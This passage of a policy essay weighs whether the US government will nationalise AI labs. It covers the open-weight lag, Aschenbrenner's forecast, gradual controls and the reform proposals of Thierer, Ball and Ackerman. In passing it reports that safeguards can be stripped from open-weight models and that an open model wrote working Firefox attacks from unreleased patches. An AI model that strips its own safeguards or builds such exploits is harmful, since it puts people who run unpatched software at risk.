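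Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares October's best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) claimed that open models already matched commercial ones for most tasks. The later estimates contradict this for the hardest work. It may be true of easier work, since Mozilla found that both kinds of model can handle tasks of less than eight hours.

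Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. By 4 November, less than five months after the ban, anyone in the world could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score than Fable 5. That does not mean Kimi is as good at hacking. But if open models remain six to seven months behind at hacking, one should match Fable 5's hacking ability by about early January 2027.

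These estimates compare open models only with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap is probably larger. The measured gap could also shrink during Anthropic's pause on new releases, even if open models improve no faster than before.

A delay of several months is still useful if defenders spend it fixing their software. But attackers can learn from the fixes too. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The delay therefore protects only people who install updates quickly.

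According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have bound Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. Safeguards inside the model don't solve the problem either, because, as Ball points out, someone who has the weights can often remove them with very little computing power. Ball says it is "unclear" how this problem will be resolved.

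Grogan argues that open weights benefit governments because a state with its own copy of a model can use it without a supplier imposing conditions or cutting off access. The Pentagon could have avoided its dispute with Anthropic by using an open-weight model, if it had been willing to accept one several months behind the best. For a government that mainly wants a dependable model, using open weights is much cheaper than buying a company.

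### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that officials would "let a random SF startup develop superintelligence". He believed that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies or be trusted to put safety ahead of competition, and that an elected government rather than a chief executive should control a technology with so much military power.

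Aschenbrenner compared the likely US government response to AI with its response to COVID-19 in early 2020, when officials first dismissed the virus and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars. He expected frightening demonstrations of AI, such as autonomous hacking, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for enormous computing clusters, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

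Aschenbrenner did not think this had to be "literal nationalization". The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture. He noted that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one. His forecast therefore fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one.

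Events have supported the first half of Aschenbrenner's forecast. AI models became alarmingly good at hacking roughly when he expected, and federal officials now test the leading ones before release. But the companies have not merged. The government tried to push Anthropic out of defence contracting in February 2026 rather than recruit it for a national project, and in September it praised the companies for policing themselves. He also expected open models to lag by a couple of years, but the gap is only months. His timetable runs to 2028, so the forecast has not failed yet.

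He thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies might set off the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) already claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all leading American labs. No project followed, which suggests that starting one would take proof of a serious theft rather than a general suspicion.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more basic objection that military importance alone does not lead to a Manhattan Project. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet the government mostly buys them from private suppliers and is often not the largest customer. These examples are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because no single steel company could have threatened the state. A commenter on the essay who defended Aschenbrenner thought it inevitable that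 the military and intelligence services would get involved, but only plausible that this would end in nationalisation.

### Gradual control and its triggers

People who forecast soft nationalisation expect the government to add controls as its security worries grow, and to take ownership only as a last resort. They argue that AI is too large and too entangled with the rest of the economy for a takeover like the Manhattan Project. Some leading developers belong to companies worth trillions of dollars. Officials would also worry that the country might lose its technical lead in a takeover. The government could get most of what it wants through testing, security rules and limits on customers.

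Critics reply that these obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a fairly normal technology. If the government feared superintelligence, Congress could find the money and change the law. This is a good argument, since Congress has acted within weeks when frightened. But fear explains why a government would want control, not why it would also need to own the company. Politicians may also take several years to become as worried as some AI researchers, and they would probably try lesser controls in the meantime.

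The Cairo Review agrees that control will grow in stages and names four developments that could speed it up: a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on private models, and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

By December 2026 the first had partly happened, because Anthropic itself had judged a model too dangerous for general release. Military dependence was growing too. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. There was less sign of the other two. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the government before the public, and the best Chinese open model was still behind the best American ones.

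The Cairo Review also predicts that cloud companies will act partly as regulators. It cites press reports that, before the June ban, Amazon's cloud business warned officials about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The warning resembled a bank's suspicious activity report, except that no general law required it and Amazon had several interests in the outcome. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, and has since released a competing model.

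The staged forecast is weak because controls can also be withdrawn. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and the Commerce Department lifted its ban on Fable 5 after 18 days. The Cairo Review predicted in June that the dispute would strengthen the case for mandatory reporting and a formal review, but six months later Congress had passed neither. The companies still make most of their important decisions alone, so the Cairo Review's claim that soft nationalisation is "already underway" is premature.

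### Thierer, Ball and Ackerman on what should happen

Adam Thierer of R Street rejects both government ownership and softer "partnerships". He thinks officials would favour a few well-connected companies, which would then try to please politicians instead of competing. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. President Jimmy Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to fix the board, but Kahn decided that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only solution was to abolish it.

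Thierer also worries about free speech. The Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over an AI company could pressure it to change how its models answer political questions.

However, Congress kept federal safety rules for aircraft and pilots when it stopped setting fares, so the airline example does not support ending all state control. The government could similarly test dangerous models without deciding which companies should succeed. Thierer leaves some room for this, since he accepts "generally applicable regulations". But general laws against hacking or fraud mostly punish people after the damage is done, which would be too late to prevent a pandemic.

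Ball proposes a middle course, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers that met a high standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. The certifiers would compete, so the government could find out which methods worked. Ball aims for "a modicum of order" and does not expect any system to give anyone absolute control over AI.

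The companies' September accord with the White House includes one part of this idea, outside auditors. It omits both government approval of the auditors and protection from lawsuits.

A developer could shop around for the most lenient certifier, although Ball includes safeguards against this. A harder problem to fix is that joining is voluntary, so a reckless company may prefer to risk the lawsuits, even though a careful one has good reason to join. A company that has won protection from lawsuits also has less to lose if someone misuses its model.

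Ackerman, who wants to nationalise the AI companies, distrusts the rules they suggest. Anthropic has promoted a draft bill under which, he writes, regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is hostile, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful, but he is right that the company is helping to decide when the state may stop it.

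Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control of the companies. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, written for Forever Wars in November 2025, he argued that if the companies ran out of money, the government could put them into receivership or impose contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory". He conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalisation, and suggested that Congress restore its old power to requisition property.

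Even with that power, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. Ackerman objects to AI's growing role in the security state, but his plan for public ownership relies on a defence law and would give the military operational control of data centres. He hopes that socialists will win power and use it democratically, but whoever won the next election would control the same companies.

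### What would settle the disagreement

The first dispute is over how dangerous the models will be. Thierer's approach works only if ordinary law can cope with the harm, while Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AI becoming a decisive weapon. The evidence from 2026 falls between the two. Models have found serious weaknesses in software and cryptography, but no army has used one to win a war. Predictions from inside the companies are much more pessimistic. Ackerman quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Outsiders cannot easily check such a figure, so officials are more likely to respond to what models have visibly done.

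The forecasts also depend on whether a disaster comes first. The closest event so far was "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's cybersecurity risks began to materialise. Emergency teams were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working, and the government did not take over any AI company. This is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a disaster that kills thousands of people. But if attackers used an open-weight model, seizing Anthropic or OpenAI would not help stop the next attack.

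The evidence is mixed on whether voluntary access will satisfy the state. Federal testing of the leading models and the early warning about cryptography, both voluntary, support Ball and Thierer's view. The February and June disputes support the Cairo Review's, because both times officials turned to compulsion when a company would not do what they wanted. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that light regulation can last. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to armies and economies, and would prefer an international agreement to halt frontier development.

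Foreign rivals' actions could matter most. Aschenbrenner thinks competition with China makes a government project necessary, whereas Thierer thinks such a project would throw away America's advantage in private enterprise. The compute figures give Thierer some support, since private companies have built a large lead in computing power without a national project. But the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind, so that lead has not produced a long lead in models.

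An American project might also provoke a Chinese one. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would rather steer its private labs than own them, because a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs. Beijing might reconsider if a vital lab resisted its guidance, if there were a threat of war over Taiwan, or if it believed that the United States had crossed a dangerous threshold first. Barnett and Scher think an American national project would prevent misuse better than light regulation would, but would carry greater risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule.

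Tighter American control could also push foreign companies toward Chinese open models, which Washington cannot turn off. Foreign companies that lost Fable 5 without warning in June have a reason to switch, and the Cairo Review expects more of them to do so each time the US government intervenes. As they switch, the government can reach fewer customers through American companies.
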